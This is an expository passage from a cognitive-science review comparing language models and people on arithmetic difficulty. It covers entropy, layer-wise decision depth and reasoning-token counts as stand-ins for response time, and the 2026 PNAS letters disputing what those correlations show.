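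GPT-J would be a good model to try. Its straight line for size contributed little to addition in Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, so removing the line might impair comparison and leave most sums intact. But the circle with period 100 also encodes approximate size, so GPT-J might still compare two-digit numbers without the line. Removing the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 is more likely to reproduce N.'s pattern, because the model would lose the last digit of a sum but keep its approximate size.

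## Response time and its analogues in models

Much of what psychologists know about mental arithmetic, including the distance, problem-size and carry effects, comes from response times. Language models have no direct counterpart, because a single forward pass uses the same number of layers for every problem and its duration depends mostly on the hardware. Researchers have instead used the model's confidence in its answer, the layer at which the answer becomes readable, and the number of tokens the model writes while reasoning. Each of these measures can stand in for human response time only under an assumption that sometimes fails.

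### Confidence in the answer

People tend to take longer to respond when several answers seem plausible. Hick's law puts this as

RT = a + b · H

H = −Σ p(r) · log₂ p(r)

where p(r) is the probability of response r, H is the entropy of the responses, and a and b are constants. Two equally likely answers give an entropy of 1, while a 99% chance of one and 1% of the other gives 0.08. To use a model's confidence as a substitute for time, researchers have to assume that people hesitate where the model's probabilities are spread out.

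In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's entropy predicts people's response times. They used Centaur, a version of Llama that they had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Across nearly 4 million response times, a regression on Centaur's entropies explained 87% of the variation, compared with 75% for the original Llama. Both figures include variation that the regressions attributed to differences between groups of data, so entropy alone explains less. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a related finding that people answered logic problems faster when a model's best answer had a larger lead over its second-best.

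Entropy can't predict differences in response time when a model is almost certain of every answer. People take longer to solve sums that equal 10 than sums that equal 3, but a model that gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% in both cases has an entropy near zero for both. In number comparison, GPT-3 was also too certain to show a distance effect unless the question was indirect.

### The layer where the answer settles

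Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for a kind of time inside the pass. They converted the residual stream after each layer ℓ into probabilities, as Zhou and colleagues did with GPT-2-XL, and compared the right answer with a wrong one:

Δ(ℓ) = log P_ℓ(right) − log P_ℓ(wrong)

A model's "time to decision" is the first layer from which Δ stays at or above zero. The assumption is that people take longer on problems where a model settles at a later layer.

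Researchers tested 18 language models and two vision models in six domains, including state capitals, animal categories and syllogisms. People asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield. On capitals with a tempting wrong answer like this, OLMo 2 13B favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one in later layers. Across the language tasks, models generally settled on an answer in later layers when an item had a tempting wrong answer. Adding measures taken across the layers to those from the final output often improved predictions of people's accuracy, response times and other signs of hesitation. But many combinations of model and measure explained almost none of the variation.

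The measure fails for some very capable models. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, favoured the correct capital from beginning to end, even for states whose largest city a person might mistake for the capital.

In arithmetic, the measure could also fail because layers seem to have fixed functions. In GPT-J, for example, some layers bring the two numbers together and later ones add them. If the same layers do these steps for every sum, the answer will become readable at about the same depth for 2 + 3 as for 8 + 7, and the measure will not show the problem-size effect.

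None of the six domains was arithmetic, but researchers could easily compare models with people using the response times that Uittenhove and colleagues collected for single-digit sums. Ties such as 6 + 6 would be the most informative, because people answer them much faster than other sums of about the same size and length.

There is more work of this kind on reading. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi et al., 2025) found that predictions from early layers best matched quick measures, such as how long people's eyes rest on a word, while predictions from later layers better matched a slower task in which people choose between two continuations. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) uses a different architecture, Mamba, which computes a step size for each token. Researchers can treat this step size as the token's processing time. These comparisons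 rely on readers and models both taking in text a word or so at a time, so the results may not carry over to working out a sum.

### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens in these steps. They assume that a problem that needs more work makes a model write more and a person think longer. In the best-known test of this assumption, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave seven kinds of problem to people and to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reused six of these tasks in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* and listed their details.

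| Task | Problems | People | Correct answers by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 84 | 60 across both formats | 96.0% |
| Arithmetic in words | 84 | | 95.1% |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 | 84.6% |
| Judging logical consistency | 20 | 84 | 83.9% |
| Relational reasoning | 84 | 310 | 72.1% |
| Intuitive reasoning | 144 | 58 | 81.6% |

The seventh task, ARC, consisted of visual puzzles in which people worked out how one coloured grid turned into another. The arithmetic problems were additions and subtractions of two or three numbers, each with one or two digits, and some needed a carry.

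Within a task, the logarithm of DeepSeek-R1's token count correlated with the logarithm of people's response times at 0.57 on average. Across the seven task averages, the correlation was 0.97. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort and ARC's grid puzzles the most for both people and models. The correlation within tasks is the better test, because almost any measure of work would put a short sum below a grid puzzle. It leaves about two thirds of the variation between problems unexplained.

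Token counts do not always track human response times. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), people and models judged 50 items made of invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini used more tokens on items that took people longer, but the study found no general match between token counts and response times across reasoning models.

### The exchange of 2026

In 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* printed three letters criticizing the study it had published, with a reply to each. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned on six of the tasks, from not at all to a high setting. Accuracy hardly changed on five of them. In a set of 12 problems, the model also wrote about as many tokens for one-digit sums as for two-digit sums, whereas people took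 longer on the two-digit ones. This comparison is the letter's evidence on sums, although later accounts describe the letter as objecting to long traces for 2 + 2.

A model that can add correctly without a reasoning trace doesn't need one to find the answer, but this objection holds only for easy sums, not for hard arithmetic. GPT-5 got most long multiplications right only when it could reason first, so many of the reasoning tokens must have helped it find the answer.

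The two findings about sums can both be right, because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise together and ignores how steeply. Suppose that

log(tokens) = α + 0.1 · log(RT)

with little scatter. The correlation would be almost perfect, yet a problem that takes people twice as long would need only 7% more tokens (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). In a set of 12 problems, that increase would be easy to miss.

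Vankov and colleagues suspect that models write more on hard problems because their training data pairs hard problems with longer worked solutions. Hu, Peng and colleagues studied six smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. The correlation with human times averaged 0.34 in these models, compared with 0.64 in DeepSeek-R1, so copying long solutions does not reliably produce the match. They conclude that the match comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. But before the imitation training, the six models were ordinary chat models, and they averaged 0.53 when prompted to think step by step. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model either, reached 0.56. Perhaps any writer's solution is longer when a problem has more steps.

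The second letter, by Y. Hu, argued that a trace may help the model produce its next words without reflecting the underlying computation. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* supports this view. Probes on two large open models, one of them a version of DeepSeek-R1, tracked which answer the model favoured internally as it wrote. The written reasoning often did not match that answer, especially early in easier tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of mathematics questions in which 30–60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers.

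De Varda and colleagues replied that traces need not be faithful to predict the cost of human thinking. This is correct as far as it goes. If a trace has F tokens of filler and k tokens for each of S necessary steps, its length is

T = F + kS

and as long as F is the same for every problem, it has no effect on the correlation between T and human time. The trace could even describe the wrong steps, provided that it described more of them for harder problems. But then the count is evidence only of how much work a problem takes, and says nothing about what the work consists of.

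In the third letter, Dujmović argued that similar profiles of behaviour do not show similar mechanisms. A bird and a car both take longer to travel further, for instance, but only the bird flaps its wings. De Varda and colleagues largely accepted this. They defended the match as a reflection of demands in the problems that any sensible solver would have to meet, not as evidence of a shared algorithm.

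### More allowed effort, and the carry effect

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, followed up the dispute by testing GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The correlation with human response times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 across the two models and the six tasks in the table, but hardly changed with the effort setting. They infer that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems, and that the setting only limits the total.

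The test was weak, however, because the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. In arithmetic, the average number of tokens was practically the same at low and high effort, so the correlation was unlikely to change much. Hu and Wang had noted that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if this happened. Their statistical comparison of the settings was also inconclusive.

Their analysis of the arithmetic problems is more useful. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, problems with two and three numbers, and one-digit with two-digit numbers. The problems that are harder for people took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. This agreement is striking, even though the three effort settings produced nearly the same traces, which makes these closer to 16 comparisons made three times.

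A carry significantly increased people's response times when the problem was written in digits (p = 0.007) but not when it was written in words (p = 0.26). GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern at every effort setting. In the smaller model, the carry effect for digits was not reliable, and with both models pooled, it fell just short of significance (p ≈ 0.08).

Hu and Wang take this as evidence against models merely being wordy, because a general tendency to write more would not appear only for carries in one format. That inference is reasonable for the larger model, but the evidence that the formats differ is weaker. Hu and Wang tested digits and words separately, and finding a significant effect in only one does not show that the two effects differ. People also take extra time to read number words, which could hide a small carry effect.

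### From matching difficulty to matching mechanism

Someone who wanted to argue from these results that people and models solve sums in the same way would have to defend three claims:

1. Response times and token counts both measure how much work a problem takes.
2. They rise on the same problems because of that work, and not for some other reason.
3. Two systems find the same problems hard only if they solve them by the same steps.

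The first claim is only partly true. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data and compared successful with failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, partly because some people gave up early. The models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones and contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually". So the same puzzles can take both people and models longer, even though they differ in when they stop. Wang left arithmetic out because the reasoning models made almost no mistakes on it, so these sums can't test this claim well, but longer multiplications could.

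For the second claim, the main rival explanation is length. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of how people and models choose the best explanation for something, the length of an item correlated with human response time at 0.67. If length also correlated with token counts at 0.85, it would by itself produce a correlation between tokens and time of

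0.67 × 0.85 ≈ 0.57

which is as high as DeepSeek-R1's average within tasks. That study removed the effect of length statistically, and the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B remained highly significant. In arithmetic, researchers can hold length constant by design. Both 24 + 35 and 27 + 38 have two-digit numbers and a two-digit answer, but only the second needs a carry. It also has larger unit digits, so they would still have to separate the carry from the problem-size effect.

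Arithmetic is most useful for testing the third claim, because researchers can specify different methods and work out which sums should be hard with each. The claim fails even for the carry effect. Someone who adds 27 and 38 from the right has to remember a carried 1. Someone who adds the tens first gets 50 and then has to change it to 60 when the units come to 15. Both should find the problem harder than 24 + 35, so the carry effect in GPT-OSS-120B fits either method. The claim also fails for human data, where a simulation that does no counting closely matched the times that Barrouillet and Thevenot attribute to very fast counting.

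Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) states the principle that agreement is poor evidence for a claim if the test could hardly have exposed the claim's flaws. A better test would use sums whose relative difficulty depends on the method. Someone who works from the right has to carry twice in both 478 + 356 and 447 + 353. Someone who has to give the hundreds digit first can settle it from the tens in 478 + 356, but has to look as far as the units in 447 + 353. If the second kind of sum were harder for both people and a model, with the size of the digits matched, they would probably share at least the order in which they process the columns. For a reasoning model, this result would apply to its written steps, and the circuits that add two numbers in a single pass could work quite differently.
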